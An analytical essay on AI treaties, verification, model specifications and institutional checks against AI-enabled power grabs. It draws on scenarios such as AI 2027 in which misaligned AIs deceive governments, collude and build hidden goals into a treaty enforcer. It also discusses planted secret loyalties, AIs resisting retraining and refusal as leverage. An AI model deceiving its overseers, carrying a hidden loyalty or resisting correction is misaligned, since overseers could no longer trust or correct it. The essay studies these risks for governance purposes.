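Consensus-1 runs on most of the world's AI chips by the end of 2028, and a speed limit replaces the treaty's ban on AI progress. In the following decades, China's government falls and countries join a world government led by the United States. Humans settle their quarter of space but never get the rest.

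The AI Futures Project expects a close race to have three main effects: companies become less willing to slow down, they release powerful models earlier, and the world has a greater variety of AIs. Early release should make the public and officials more alert, as the hospital deaths do in the story. Greater variety makes it more likely both that at least one AI is aligned and that at least one is not. The scenario barely addresses whether a closer race would make companies more careless, because OpenBrain already spent only 3 per cent of its computing power on alignment in *AI 2027*.

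Much of the story could also happen if every AI were aligned. China stole Agent-2 without the model's help, smaller countries would still fear American domination, and one of them might still attack a data centre. But the publication of Agent-4's weights and the secret division of space both depend on misaligned AIs, and the treaty largely does too. Elara-3 advises the White House to negotiate because the other AIs are behind many of the threats and don't fear retaliation the way human leaders do. If only governments had made those threats, America might have ignored them. The story is therefore weak evidence that rivals with aligned AIs would make peace.

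Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the project, found the upheaval a little too fast and the treaty a little too optimistic, although similar things often happen in the group's tabletop exercises. He thought the United States might instead have kept racing and won, or a third world war might have broken out. The scenario's author tried an ending without Consensus-1 and another in which it protected the interests of many nations, but could not make either work.

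### How could rivals bind themselves?

If rivals wanted a treaty, each would need some assurance that the others could not secretly train a stronger system. The table compares four ways to provide that assurance. The last column assumes that one side's AI secretly serves someone else or pursues its own goals.

| Method | What stops cheating | What a disloyal AI could do |
|---|---|---|
| Inspection | Inspectors count chips, check cables and look for undeclared sites | Mislead the experts who interpret the findings, or help to hide a site |
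| Monitored chips | Chips report what they are doing, or stop working without regular approval | Plant a flaw in the design, or find a way around the controls |
| Joint development | Neither side can train or change the shared system alone | Give the shared system a hidden loyalty |
| Treaty-enforcing AI | Most chips can run only the enforcer | Build its own goals into the enforcer |

Inspection needs the least new technology. *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025) identifies two general difficulties with checking an AI agreement. One is a trade-off between transparency and security, since an inspector who sees enough to confirm what a data centre is doing may also see valuable secrets. The other is that negative claims are harder to verify than positive ones. Letting inspectors into a data centre proves that it exists, but not that the country has no others.

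In the first months of the scenario's treaty, countries shut down about 90 per cent of the world's AI computing power and cut the high-speed cables between the remaining chips to prevent training. Inspectors can easily check both measures. Intelligence agencies hope that hidden chips make up less than 5 per cent of the total. But even 5 per cent would be half as much as the 10 per cent still running legally, and the hidden chips would still have the cables needed for training. A country that held most of them might be the only one able to train a new model.

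Monitored chips would allow data centres to stay open. One of Herd's readers described a design in which each chip has a counter that only moves forward and needs a certificate to run for a given range of counts. The treaty's administrators would sign the certificates with a secret key that nobody could discover by examining the chip. A country that seized a data centre would soon run out of valid certificates. It might try to reset the counters and reuse old certificates, so designers would spread the counter and the checks across the whole chip to make large-scale tampering impractical.

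Herd doubted that any chip could resist a skilled government that had physical possession of it. He also thought that existing chips, which lack such controls, might already be enough for human-level AI once algorithms improved. The parties to a treaty would therefore have to find the existing chips as well as control new ones.

Disloyal AIs could weaken both methods. After the Americans publish their test results for Agent-4, Deep-2 persuades most Chinese experts to doubt them. A government that relied on such an AI to check chip designs or analyse satellite photographs might miss a violation or wrongly accuse a rival of one. Human inspectors who counted chips and checked cables themselves would be harder to mislead.

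### Who would design the enforcer?

A treaty-enforcing AI could respond to violations faster than any human institution. Consensus-1 can keep the peace because most of the world's chips can't run anything else, so a government that broke the treaty would have little computing power to resist with. But its loyalty depends on the AIs that designed it. Agent-4 and Deep-2 trust Consensus-1 because they helped build it. Many world leaders trust it because they think the treaty is narrower than it is, can't detect deception by AIs much more intelligent than they are, and have few alternatives besides war.

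*AI 2027* includes a treaty-enforcing AI in both of its endings. In the "race" ending, the treaty is a sham because the American and Chinese AIs are both misaligned. They present their joint successor as a compromise between the two countries, but it is a compromise between the two AIs, and it later kills almost everyone.

The treaty in the "slowdown" ending is real, but China does not get the bargain it thinks it signed. Both countries replace their chips with tamper-evident ones that run the enforcer, and destroy the old chips at the same rate. China's AI, DeepCent-2, is misaligned, and the Americans find out. They agree to keep this secret and let the AI have a few distant star systems, and in return DeepCent-2 persuades China to accept much less than it could have demanded.

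An aligned AI on one side therefore isn't enough to make a treaty fair to both. Elara-3 and the American AI in the slowdown ending serve American interests and have no duty to tell the Chinese government that its own system is betraying it. Each country would need its own way to check the enforcer, preferably one that didn't depend on the AI that negotiated the treaty.

### Shared ownership and Intelsat

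Rivals could also build one superintelligence together. If each had its own engineers on the project and had to approve every training run, none could get ahead by breaking a promise about its separate research. A partner might still copy the weights and continue alone, or use its engineers to plant a secret loyalty in the system.

Intelsat, the international satellite organisation, is a precedent for shared ownership of a strategic technology. The United States founded it in 1964 with a group of other countries, mostly allies, that could not easily have built a global satellite network on their own. Members' votes depended on how much they invested. The American company Comsat started with 61 per cent of the votes, but important decisions also needed the support of other members holding at least 12.5 per cent, so the United States could block these decisions but could not make them alone.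 Under a permanent agreement that took effect in 1973, no member could cast more than 40 per cent of the votes. Intelsat became a private company in 2001.

Intelsat shows that a country with a technological lead may accept less than full control if it gets money, customers and goodwill in return. A similar AI project might let the United States keep the largest share while giving its allies access and a veto over some uses.

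The comparison with Intelsat has serious limits. A member that lost a vote might have to pay more for telephone calls, but the other members could not use the satellites to conquer it. If partners jointly owned a superintelligence, the country that hosted the data centre could seize it. Intelsat's members could also check that a satellite was carrying their calls, but partners might be unable to check whose interests a superintelligence served. And the Soviet Union, America's main rival, stayed out of Intelsat and helped to found a separate organisation. An AI project without China might strengthen America's alliances without ending the race.

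### AI 2040: Plan A

In July 2026 the AI Futures Project, the group behind these scenarios, published *AI 2040*, subtitled "Plan A", which it describes as a recommendation rather than a prediction. In the scenario, the American and Chinese governments delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. Axios reported that the plan calls for a "verified slowdown", in which several companies in several countries develop AI slowly and safely. Progress that might otherwise take a year would take about a decade.

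The two governments would first have to make sure every AI chip was in a data centre that both could audit. According to *Introducing Plan A*, on the blog Astral Codex Ten, controlling new chips would be easy. Only a few companies design advanced AI chips and only a few factories can make them, all in the United States, China or countries that depend heavily on one of them. The governments would allow sales only to licensed customers and send auditors to check. The post says existing chips would be only slightly harder to find.

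The countries would use the extra time to solve alignment and spread AI's benefits and power more widely. Economic growth would still be very fast. In their introduction to a podcast about the plan, Rodriguez and Cox write that only 8 per cent of Americans would have paid work by the mid-2030s. A "Citizen's Dividend" would support the rest. The governments would prepare a form of deterrence called Mutually Assured Compute Destruction, in which a country that broke the deal would expect to lose its computing power. Humans would eventually hand control to the AIs, but only once they were certain the AIs were fully aligned.

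Spreading progress over ten years instead of one would also ease the commitment problem, because power would shift more gradually. But Herd would probably worry about the plan to spread power across more companies and countries, because each additional holder might attack. The plan therefore depends on audits that remain effective as the number of holders grows.

Semafor reported that people who favour faster AI development had already criticised the plan, dismissing the idea that superintelligence would inevitably destroy humanity. Kokotajlo told Semafor that his group were "not exactly de-growthers", and argued that people could enjoy the benefits of growth only if they avoided the risks.

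Other critics take the danger seriously but doubt that the deal would work. *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* approves of letting people outside the companies understand how AIs are trained, but objects that the plan has no procedures for making decisions. For example, inspectors might establish that China has started a large training run, but the two governments could still disagree about whether the run is dangerous and who has the authority to stop it.

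Friedman argues in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility* that verification can't give either country a reason to stay in the agreement as technology, leaders and relative power change. The countries would also have to trust the inspectors, the monitoring equipment and the original declarations of how many chips each had. The plan aims to cover about 99 per cent of the world's AI computing power. If there were 20 million advanced AI chips, the remaining 1 per cent would be 200,000, enough for a very large data centre.

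Friedman adds that, by the project's own assessment, many of the necessary systems do not exist yet, and some of the main work has not started or is behind schedule. This is probably the most urgent objection, since in the scenario superintelligence would have arrived in 2030 without the deal. A government could answer it by starting to develop the systems now, without waiting for a treaty. His point about motives is harder to answer, because a country that expects to win may not want a slowdown even if it can verify one.

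### Where the US–China dialogue stands

The United States and China have agreed to much more modest measures. At a summit in Washington in late September 2026, Trump and Xi agreed to hold regular talks on the risks and benefits of AI and to set up a channel for reporting AI incidents, according to Mint's *US-China AI hotline?*. The US calls the talks the US-China Super Intelligence Dialogue, but "super intelligence" is Trump's preferred term for AI of any kind. China calls them an "artificial intelligence intergovernmental dialogue". China also wants the United Nations to have a central role in governing AI, according to Yeni Şafak's *China calls US AI dialogue 'important pathway' for global governance*.

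Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent leads the American side of the dialogue. In a November speech quoted in the Russian state media report *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (Sputnik, 2026), he said the two countries also expected to share methods for testing advanced models before release. If they do, their experts might start to agree on what makes a model dangerous, and any treaty would need that agreement. But sharing test methods would not let either country check what the other is building.

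The incident channel still needs a lot of work. In VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, the consultant Paul Triolo said that each government would first need to make its own companies report serious incidents, and that the two would then have to agree on which incidents to report to each other. One likely example is an AI agent breaking into computers in the other country, much as an OpenAI agent reportedly broke into an Australian government health portal. On 19 November, Veja's *O pedido de Xi Jinping aos EUA para manter a IA* reported that the two sides were still due to settle the details.

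Trump and Xi met again that day in Shenzhen. Xi called for closer coordination to keep AI under human control, while Trump told the wider summit that he opposed any "globalist" regulation of it. The next day, Bessent told CNBC that the two leaders had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). But VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* noted that no written statement from the talks included this agreement. The agreement has no published definition of a military decision and no known means of verification.

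In the same week, the Trump administration moved to stop Chinese companies from using advanced AI chips remotely, according to Mint's *Trump, Xi Agreed on AI Curb in Military Action, Bessent Says*. The move shows that Washington still wants to slow China's progress without accepting similar limits on its own, though it does not rule out cooperation on safety. Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official quoted by VOA, thought the September agreements might be close to the most the current relationship allows.

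There seems to be no public report that the formal round of talks planned for November took place. Trump and Xi expect to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in December, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*.

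## Can the AI be built to refuse a part in power grabs?

A treaty between governments would not stop any of them from using AI against its own citizens. Developers could make that harder by writing limits into the model specification and training the model to refuse orders that break them, whoever gives the orders. The specification might miss a case, however, and training might not make the model follow it.

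### What the rules might be

Forethought recommends above all that AI systems follow the law and refuse to help others break it. A system that did so would not join a military coup or hack a government. In *Law-Following AI*, a Fordham Law Review article, O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues (2025) argue that AI agents in high-stakes settings such as government should be loyal to their principals only within the law, and should refuse illegal orders. They call agents that will break the law for their principals "AI henchmen".

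Earlier scholars mostly assumed that programmers would have to translate laws into computer code one rule at a time. O'Keefe and his co-authors point out that language models can already read and reason about ordinary legal texts. They propose placing legal duties directly on AI agents, starting with core parts of constitutional and criminal law.

However, some steps towards a coup are legal. Forethought's example is giving a model a secret loyalty, which might not break any law. A ruler who controls the legislature can also change the law, and a law-following system would then help with actions it had previously refused. Forethought therefore suggests that systems follow only orders that fit the official purpose of the institution they work for. A government's AI would not help a party win an election, and a company's AI would not help executives escape their board's oversight.

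Forethought also suggests a stricter rule for fully autonomous weapons, which would never fire on the country's own citizens. Only human soldiers would deal with a domestic rebellion. A machine could follow this rule without deciding whether an order was legal, though it would still have to tell citizens from foreign invaders. Armies could also divide control of the machines among many officers, or make large groups of machines wait until several people had approved an order. Forethought also wants a remote off-switch as a last resort, one that doesn't depend on what the AI has learned. Whoever held the switch could disable the army's machines during a coup, so the switch would need protection too.

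Rules about work on later models are the hardest to write. Forethought wants AI systems to refuse to help anyone evade a laboratory's security or plant a secret loyalty, but honest researchers do similar work. Lamerton and Roger, for example, had to plant a loyalty to test whether auditors could find it. A laboratory could allow such work but keep records and compare them with each person's official duties. Or the AI could refuse to help until several people had signed off, with more signatures required for projects that use more computing power.

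Forethought proposes that the system refuse to help with a coup and also alert independent people to the request, which would make asking dangerous. The system would need a list of people to alert, however, and a plotter who could edit that list could have the warnings sent to himself.

### What Anthropic and OpenAI have written

Anthropic published its current style of constitution for Claude in January 2026. The constitution ranks the people Claude works for, and *Corporations Constituting Intelligence* uses the constitution's own term for this ranking, "principal hierarchy". Anthropic's instructions come before those of operators, the businesses that build products on Claude, and operators' instructions come before those of users.

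Power grabs are an exception to this ranking. In *Claude's Constitution and the trap of corporate AI ethics*, Belshaw describes how Anthropic compares Claude to a soldier who refuses to fire on peaceful demonstrators. Claude should likewise refuse to help concentrate power illegitimately, even if Anthropic asks. In Anthropic's view, one of the worst possible outcomes would be for people, including its own employees, to use AI to "illegitimately and non-collaboratively seize power". Helping with the most extreme seizures is one of a few things Claude must never do. In lesser cases, Claude has to judge legitimacy for itself by asking whether the process is fair and open and whether the people gaining power remain accountable.

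OpenAI relies more on a chain of command. Its *Model Spec* (2025) ranks root rules highest, followed by OpenAI's system-level instructions, developers' instructions, users' instructions and weak defaults. Root rules come only from the Spec and its detailed policies, so even a message from OpenAI cannot override them. The same root rules would therefore apply whether an illegal order came from an OpenAI executive or a customer, but the company could still rewrite those rules.

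The 2025 edition also contains "red lines", in which OpenAI promises not to allow its models to be used for persecution, mass surveillance or "eroding participation in civic processes". OpenAI revised the Spec on 29 October 2026. Zvi Mowshowitz compared the two editions in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* and found the red lines unchanged and the chain of command fundamentally the same.

| Issue | Anthropic's constitution for Claude (January 2026) | OpenAI's Model Spec (October 2025 and October 2026) |
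|---|---|---|
| Concentration of power | Claude refuses to help with an illegitimate seizure, even for Anthropic | OpenAI rules out uses that undermine human autonomy or civic participation, and root rules forbid breaking the law |
| Conflicting instructions | Anthropic usually outranks operators, who usually outrank users | The higher level wins, and at the same level the later instruction wins; if two root rules conflict, the 2025 edition tells the model to do nothing |
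| Compromised developer | Claude withdraws its help and becomes passive, but does not resist shutdown or retraining | The 2026 edition tells the model to report signs of compromised oversight and to support correction and shutdown |

The last row covers cases such as a thief running stolen weights, or an Anthropic employee training Claude without authorisation. Claude should then stop obeying, but without lying, sabotaging anything or copying itself elsewhere. The same applies if Anthropic's official leadership is guilty of extreme misconduct. OpenAI's guidance on this is newer. Infobae's *ChatGPT ahora tiene su propio manual de ética y valores* (2026) reported that the October revision added explicit guidance on supporting human oversight and correction. An AI that becomes passive stops helping the plotters but may leave everyone else unaware of them, and reporting compromised oversight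 helps only if the report reaches somebody outside the plot.

The companies also differ in how much they want a model to judge for itself. OpenAI wrote in March 2026, in *our approach to the model spec*, that benefiting humanity is OpenAI's goal and not "a goal we want our models to pursue autonomously", and that it wants them to follow the chain of command. By October it was asking for somewhat more. *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* calls for good judgement in situations that instructions don't address, combined with faithfulness to human intent and oversight. Mowshowitz still sees a wide contrast between OpenAI's rules of action and Anthropic's emphasis on character and virtue.

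A plotter would look for a gap in the rules if the system follows fixed rules, and would write a convincing justification if it uses its own judgement. Forethought warns that military leaders could have an AI help them write that justification.

Two additions in the 2026 Spec close likely gaps. The model should not get around a prohibition by acting indirectly or delegating the task, for example to another AI. It should also treat the side effects of its actions as real even if the task looks like a simulation. Without this rule, a general could get the model's help with a real coup by describing it as a war game. But explicit instructions can override the rule, so the protection it offers depends largely on who may give them.

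These documents may not cover the systems that matter most in a coup. Anthropic has said some of its specialised models do not fully fit the constitution, and an army could ask any supplier for a model with different rules. Mowshowitz also complains that many of OpenAI's new examples have obvious answers and so do not teach the model what to do in difficult cases.

### How well do models follow the texts?

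In March 2026, Guo and Wolfe's *Introducing Model Spec Evals* presented tests of how well models follow OpenAI's Spec. The Spec also covers matters such as honesty, personality and style, so a model could score well overall even if it never refused to help with a coup. When OpenAI published the October edition, it said that its current models did not yet fully reflect that edition, according to CNA's *OpenAI says human intent at center of updated AI model guidelines*.

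A useful test of whether a model refuses to help with power grabs would put it in many realistic plots to seize power, including absurd and controversial ones. Forethought wants several independent groups to run such tests and developers to revise the specification whenever the model helps a plotter. It also wants a team to attack the whole system by trying to obtain a version of the model without guardrails or to plant a secret loyalty.

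Even a high refusal rate would do little good if plotters could keep trying. Suppose a system refuses 95 per cent of requests to help with a coup, and each rewording has an independent chance of success. After 20 attempts, a plotter has a 64 per cent chance of getting help at least once. Now suppose that each refusal has a 50 per cent chance of alerting somebody who stops the plotter. The chance of getting help before being stopped is 0.05/(0.05 + 0.95 × 0.5), or about 10 per cent. The alerts make the same refusal rate much more effective.

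A careful plotter might never trigger a refusal. Lobbying, drafting emergency laws and searching for weaknesses in a computer network are often legitimate, and the plotter can spread them over many conversations. Forethought therefore suggests reviewing patterns of use together with each user's job. A request to search for network weaknesses makes sense from a network engineer but may look odd from the president's campaign manager.

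### A president against a legislature

A constitutional crisis is a harder case, because both sides may claim to be preventing a coup. For example, a legislature votes to remove a president, who says that too few members were present for the vote to be valid, declares an emergency and stays in office. An AI runs the government's communications and payments and directs some of the army's robots. Before the country's highest court has ruled, the president orders the AI to lock the legislators out of their building and computer network, and the legislature orders it to obey the vice president instead of the president.

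An AI whose rule is "obey the president" locks the doors. Even if the legislature's vote was valid, it can't appeal to the rule unless it can persuade the AI that the vice president is now president. The AI might settle this by checking whose credentials still work. The rule then favours whoever controls the credentials, who is probably the sitting president at the start of the crisis.

Even under the fairer-sounding rule "obey the law", someone has to decide whether the vote was valid. Forethought examines three ways an AI could interpret an unclear text, and each gives somebody power. If the AI follows what the drafters meant, they may gain power through intentions that nobody else could see. If it predicts what a court would decide, a court that the president has filled with allies gains more power than courts have today. People would ignore a court that baselessly claimed the right to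 govern the country, but an AI trained to defer to it might not. Forethought prefers that the AI predict what the judges would say in good faith, but admits that this is less well defined.

The AI could also interpret the constitution itself, but this would reward whoever found the best loophole. For example, if the constitution requires half the members to be "present", the AI has to decide whether members attending by video count. It also needs to know how many attended, and either side might falsify the attendance record, so the AI could reach the wrong answer even if it interpreted the constitution perfectly.

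If the AI stands aside, it refuses both orders. The legislators keep their building for the moment, and the president keeps whatever human soldiers will still obey. This favours the side that needs the AI least. If the army is mostly robots, the president loses the means to remove the legislature by force. If most of the soldiers are human, the president can send them in, and the AI will not cut off their communications.

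| Rule | Whom it favours | How somebody could exploit it |
|---|---|---|
| Obey the president | The sitting president, or whoever holds the president's credentials | Steal the credentials, or refuse to leave office |
| Obey the law, as a court would read it | The side with more friends on the court | Appoint loyal judges before the crisis |
| Obey the law, as the AI reads it | The side with the better text or evidence | Find a loophole or falsify the facts |
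| Obey the latest order | Whoever can reach the system quickly and often | Block the other side's access |
| Stand aside | The side with more people and weapons outside the AI's control | Invent a dispute to switch the system off |

The fourth rule, that the later instruction wins, is how OpenAI's Spec treats two instructions of equal rank. This is sensible for a customer who changes their mind, but if a president and a legislature had equal rank, the AI would switch sides each time one of them countermanded the other. The rule also makes it hard for controllers to bind themselves. Mowshowitz discusses a user who tells the model not to let them order sweets on impulse. Under the Spec, the user can later override this openly, and Mowshowitz thinks people should be able to make such restrictions on themselves harder to undo. A legislature might want the same protection, for example by ordering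 the AI to ignore any emergency decree that a frightened majority later passes.

An AI that stands aside in a power struggle would still have to keep hospitals and air defences working and pay soldiers their wages. A reasonable rule would have it continue routine services under the last undisputed instructions, and refuse any new order to use force or take away the other side's powers. But paying the army helps whoever commands it. The AI might also have locked the legislature's doors on the president's orders an hour before it realised there was a dispute. Doing nothing would then preserve the president's advantage, so the rule would have to require the AI to unlock the doors.

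Something similar happened in Russia in 1993. In September President Boris Yeltsin dissolved the parliament, which he had no constitutional power to do. The Constitutional Court ruled against him, and the parliament declared the vice president, Alexander Rutskoi, acting president. The army hesitated, but on 4 October its tanks shelled the parliament building and Yeltsin won. An AI that followed the court would have sided with the parliament, and one that obeyed the commander-in-chief would have sided with Yeltsin. If the AI had stood aside, the army would still have decided the outcome.

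Standing aside from the use of force is a sensible rule for the AI in the hours or days before a court decides. It doesn't guarantee that the lawful side wins, but it means a leader still has to persuade human soldiers and officials, who can refuse. The rule is harder to defend after a court has ruled, because staying neutral would then help the side that ignores the ruling.

### Can a system refuse orders and still accept correction?

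An AI that never refuses an order serves whoever controls it, but one that can refuse may misjudge when to do so. For example, training might accidentally teach an AI to treat every tax rise as an illegitimate seizure of power. It would then confidently refuse a lawful government's orders to help raise taxes, and if it also resisted retraining, nobody could correct the mistake.

Anthropic gives priority to avoiding this second problem. Claude's first duty, ahead of its other ethical values, is to avoid undermining legitimate human efforts to oversee and correct it. Anthropic reasons that training is imperfect, so a model could have bad values without knowing it. Claude may still act as a conscientious objector by declining an order and saying why, but it should not use deception or sabotage to stop its controllers from shutting it down or changing it.

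A rough calculation shows what this compromise can achieve. Suppose there is a 10 per cent chance that the controllers will attempt a power grab, and a 5 per cent chance that training has given the system harmful values. Assume for now that people always notice harmful values in time and can correct them if the system allows it, and ignore the small chance that both problems occur.

A system that obeys every order then leads to disaster 10 per cent of the time, when its controllers turn bad. A system that refuses bad orders and resists correction leads to disaster 5 per cent of the time, when its own values are bad. A system that refuses bad orders but accepts correction leads to disaster only if its controllers turn bad and manage to retrain it. If bad controllers have a probability r of retraining it, the risk of disaster is 10r per cent. That is 2 per cent if r is 0.2, but 10 per cent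 if they can always retrain it, the same as for a system that obeys every order.

The compromise beats a system that resists correction if r is below 0.5. If people noticed only half of all harmful values in time, both correctable designs would lead to disaster another 2.5 per cent of the time, and r would have to be below 0.25. The case for a system that accepts correction therefore depends on how well people can detect harmful values and how hard it is for bad controllers to retrain the system.

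Refusing orders may also become harder to distinguish from resisting correction as AI takes over AI research. Today human engineers can retrain a model without its help. If AI systems did nearly all of that work, refusing to help could prevent a correction as effectively as open resistance. The AI would need to help with approved corrections and refuse unapproved ones, so it would have to recognise who has the authority to approve them within a laboratory, as in the case of the president and the legislature.

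Refusal on a large scale is also a form of power. If an economy depended on one AI system and the system wrongly concluded that the government was illegitimate, its refusal to work would resemble a general strike. Ministers might agree to its terms to get the electricity back. A safer design would run essential services on simple software that works whether or not the AI considers the government legitimate.

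### Controllers who retrain the system

People who want a more obedient system might change its rules. An article in Lawfare objects that Anthropic's constitution borrows the authority of public law for a corporate product, while Anthropic keeps ultimate authority over the model. A constitution normally limits the people in charge, but Anthropic can amend Claude's whenever it likes. Claude's promise not to resist retraining strengthens this objection, because plotters who controlled the official training process would not have to overcome resistance from the model.

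Making the document very hard to amend would also be risky, because being unable to remove a mistake might be as dangerous as letting one person delete a rule. Mowshowitz argues in *Open Problems With Claude's Constitution* that it is obviously too early to do this, since the current text is at best a second draft and circumstances will change quickly.

As a middle course, a laboratory can let its leaders amend the specification only if several people agree, and train the AIs that do its research not to help with changes that lack this approval. A chief executive who wanted a secret change would then need human engineers to make it, and one of them might report the plan. Forethought also suggests that different human teams control different stages of training and that several people review the code. The laboratory could take a digital fingerprint of the finished weights and keep copies in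 several safe places. Any later alteration to the weights would change the fingerprint.

A fingerprint can show that somebody has changed the model, but not whether the original was loyal. It also helps only if someone independent compares it with the model in use, so institutions outside the laboratory need to check that approval rules are followed.

Someone planning a power grab might avoid the official model. Laboratories give some employees "helpful-only" versions with few guardrails, and ordinary research often involves further training that could produce another one. Forethought would prefer laboratories not to train such models. If they do, it wants them to record every use or require several people to unlock the model. These measures slow researchers down, which gives executives a publicly defensible reason to remove them.

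Forethought accepts that a determined leader could remove many of these protections, but thinks they would still help. Some people would seize power only if they had an easy opportunity, and approval rules take that opportunity away. Other powerful people may also object when a leader tries to remove the rules, since they don't know who would benefit.

Forethought hoped that contracts would be harder to remove, because a government cannot change a supplier's terms on its own. Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon partly supports this, since the company kept its two limits. But those limits bound only Claude, not the government. A rule against power grabs would need to cover every capable system the government could buy.

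None of these approval rules would restrain a foreign government that had stolen the weights, because its own engineers could retrain the model without asking anyone. If the stolen system recognised the theft and became passive, the thieves would lose some time, which might matter if the original owner's next model was only weeks away.

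## Which institutions could keep the controllers in check and in place?

Rules written into a model or a laboratory's procedures last only as long as the people in charge keep them, so somebody outside has to notice when those people stop and be able to respond. Boards, auditors, legislatures and courts could do this. Their aims would be to protect lawful controllers, such as an elected president or a properly appointed board, from people who want to overthrow them, and to keep those controllers accountable, so that voters, judges or directors can still correct or remove them.

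Keeping controllers in check can conflict with keeping them in place. Robot guards that obeyed only the president would protect an elected president from a military coup, but they would also protect a president who refused to leave after losing an election. If any judge could switch the guards off, the president would be easier to remove lawfully, but a judge who had joined a plot could leave the president defenceless. Many dictators have made themselves safer from coups by splitting their armies into rival forces, but this did not make them more accountable to their subjects.

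### Six measures against a coup

Forethought recommends the measures in this table and says they have to work by the time AI can give real help with a coup. The more specific deadlines, and most of the judgements about who could remove each measure, are inferences from Forethought's arguments.

| Measure | Contest it addresses | Who could remove it | Needed before |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approval by several people | One member of the controlling group against the others | The approvers acting together, or whoever appoints them | AI systems can carry out major orders without human staff |
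| Security that binds senior executives | A chief executive against the board and the government | The chief executive, unless the board or the law insists on it | AI systems can retrain models without human engineers |
| Independent audits | Anyone who plants a secret loyalty, against everyone else | The laboratory, or the legislature if a law requires the audits | Models start to build their successors |
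| Capabilities shared with several bodies | A faction with exclusive access, against the rest of the country | Whoever controls the computers | A laboratory keeps its best system for internal use |
| Military systems from several suppliers | A supplier or hacker against the state | The defence ministry, or one laboratory that pulls far ahead | Armed forces rely on autonomous weapons |
| Legislative oversight | A head of state or company against the rest of the country | A majority of legislators, or an executive that ignores them | A secret project begins |

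Approval rules must balance stopping illegal orders against letting lawful ones through. Suppose that each official has a 10 per cent chance of approving an illegal order and a 10 per cent chance of blocking a lawful one, independently of the others. If five officials must all agree, they almost never approve an illegal order, but they block a lawful one 41 per cent of the time. If any three of the five are enough, each mistake happens a little less than 1 per cent of the time. A majority rule therefore looks best for most decisions, while unanimity suits orders that can safely wait. These results depend on the officials judging independently, which they would not do if the president had chosen all five for their loyalty.

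Ordinary security mainly guards against outsiders and junior staff. Forethought worries more about senior executives, who may already have permission to use a model without guardrails or the power to demand it. A laboratory could be well protected against Chinese hackers and still let its chief executive retrain a model alone, so the two kinds of security need separate tests.

Auditors would need to do much more than question the finished model. Forethought wants them to see the model's internal activity, its training data, the code that produced the model and the data, and the history of changes to that code. Lamerton and Roger's experiment supports this, since questioning their models usually failed while checking the training data often worked. If a company won't give outsiders that much access, Forethought would accept an internal team with full access alongside outside auditors with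 less. This is a weak substitute if the chief executive can dismiss the internal team.

How widely to share a capability depends on what it does. Forethought would publish most tools for strategy and political advice, because a campaign manager with a superhuman adviser is less dangerous if the opponent has one too. It would give hacking tools first to people who protect important systems. Several government bodies would supervise weapons research without releasing the results. A laboratory's staff and auditors would have the same research AI as its executives. Where sharing is too dangerous, outside bodies would at least read the records of how others used the system. Equal access to a model may still be a weak check if the president's office can run a million copies and a parliamentary committee can run ten.

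Buying from several suppliers works only if they don't all depend on the same source. If three manufacturers used the same laboratory's AI to design an army's robots, a secret loyalty in that AI could be passed on to every robot. Forethought therefore wants the army's machines to come from several AI projects as well as several manufacturers. The defence ministry would probably pay more and have trouble getting the machines to work together, which would give a future minister a respectable reason to drop the rule.

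Legislators need information about AI laboratories to supervise them. Forethought wants laboratories to tell representatives of all the major parties what their systems can do, including unreleased ones, and wants legislatures to hire people who can understand the answers. Independent auditors would check that the information was accurate and that any omissions were justified. But if the president's party has a majority and follows the president, legislative oversight restrains a company much better than it restrains the president.

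Audits and shared capabilities also help to protect lawful controllers, because a government is safer if it knows that no supplier has corrupted its army. Approval rules do this less reliably, because an elected government that needs five signatures to use its defences might lose to plotters who can act without approval.

### One national project or several?

A government might think all these measures would be easier to apply if it first merged the country's laboratories. Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024), a self-described rough research note, compares a single merged project with several separate ones on racing, security and the concentration of power. It tentatively concludes that a merger would probably do more harm than good. It describes this conclusion as very uncertain, but argues against being very confident that a merger would be good.

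Competition gives companies a reason to rush and neglect safety. Merging them into a single project would remove most of the domestic pressure, although the project's own teams might still race one another. But companies also compete to look responsible, and they publish safety research and expose one another's mistakes. Regulation could also limit the worst of the rushing without a merger.

Merging the American laboratories could help or hurt the United States in a race with China. Pooling the country's chips might speed up research and create a lead large enough to allow a pause before superintelligence. But a merger might also bring more bureaucracy and fewer new ideas, and China might respond by merging its own laboratories. Even with a lead, a government that had justified the merger as a way to beat China would find it politically difficult to pause.

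It is similarly uncertain whether a single project would be more secure. It would have fewer systems to defend and could have the government's best protection, but it would also be a more valuable target. Suppose that each of three projects has an independent 10 per cent chance of losing its weights in a year. The chance that at least one does is about 27 per cent, so a single project is more secure only if its own chance is lower than that, even with thieves concentrating on it. A government might also be able to protect several projects as well as it could protect one, which would remove much of the advantage of merging them.

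The strongest argument against a merger is that someone seeking power would need to seize only one organization. The merged organization's leaders would have no competitor able to examine their models for secret loyalties, and no commercial reason to sell their best system to anyone else. The government and the army would depend on a single supplier, so its hidden flaws would be in everything they bought.

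Having several projects also means having several sets of leaders who might attempt a coup. Suppose each set has a 10 per cent chance of trying, and an attempt from inside a single project succeeds 60 per cent of the time. The risk of a successful coup with one project is then 6 per cent. With three projects, the total risk is lower than that only if the rivals' scrutiny reduces each attempt's chance of success to about 20 per cent or less. This seems achievable while the projects are close in ability, but if one pulls far ahead, the country has the disadvantages of both a single project and several.

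The comparison therefore depends on how China would respond, whether a government can protect several laboratories at once, whether the laboratories would stay close together, and whether checks inside a merged project would survive once it became powerful. Forethought is most doubtful about the checks. A merged project could let many companies adapt its models and compete to sell them, and could bar itself from lobbying or buying media companies. But the project's leaders could abandon these policies, whereas a company with real competitors has to sell good products to survive.

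If a government merged the laboratories anyway, Forethought would prefer a partnership with private companies to nationalisation, with legislative committees, courts and ideally allied countries supervising it. As a model for sharing decisions between countries, it mentions the Quebec Agreement of 1943, in which Britain and the United States promised not to use atomic weapons against anyone else without each other's consent. But Britain gave up its veto in 1948, when it was by far the weaker partner, which makes the precedent less reassuring.

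### What binds a chief executive in December 2026?

| Arrangement | Legal force in early December 2026 | What it can do to a chief executive |
|---|---|---|
| Company board | Company law and the company's own charter | Dismiss them |
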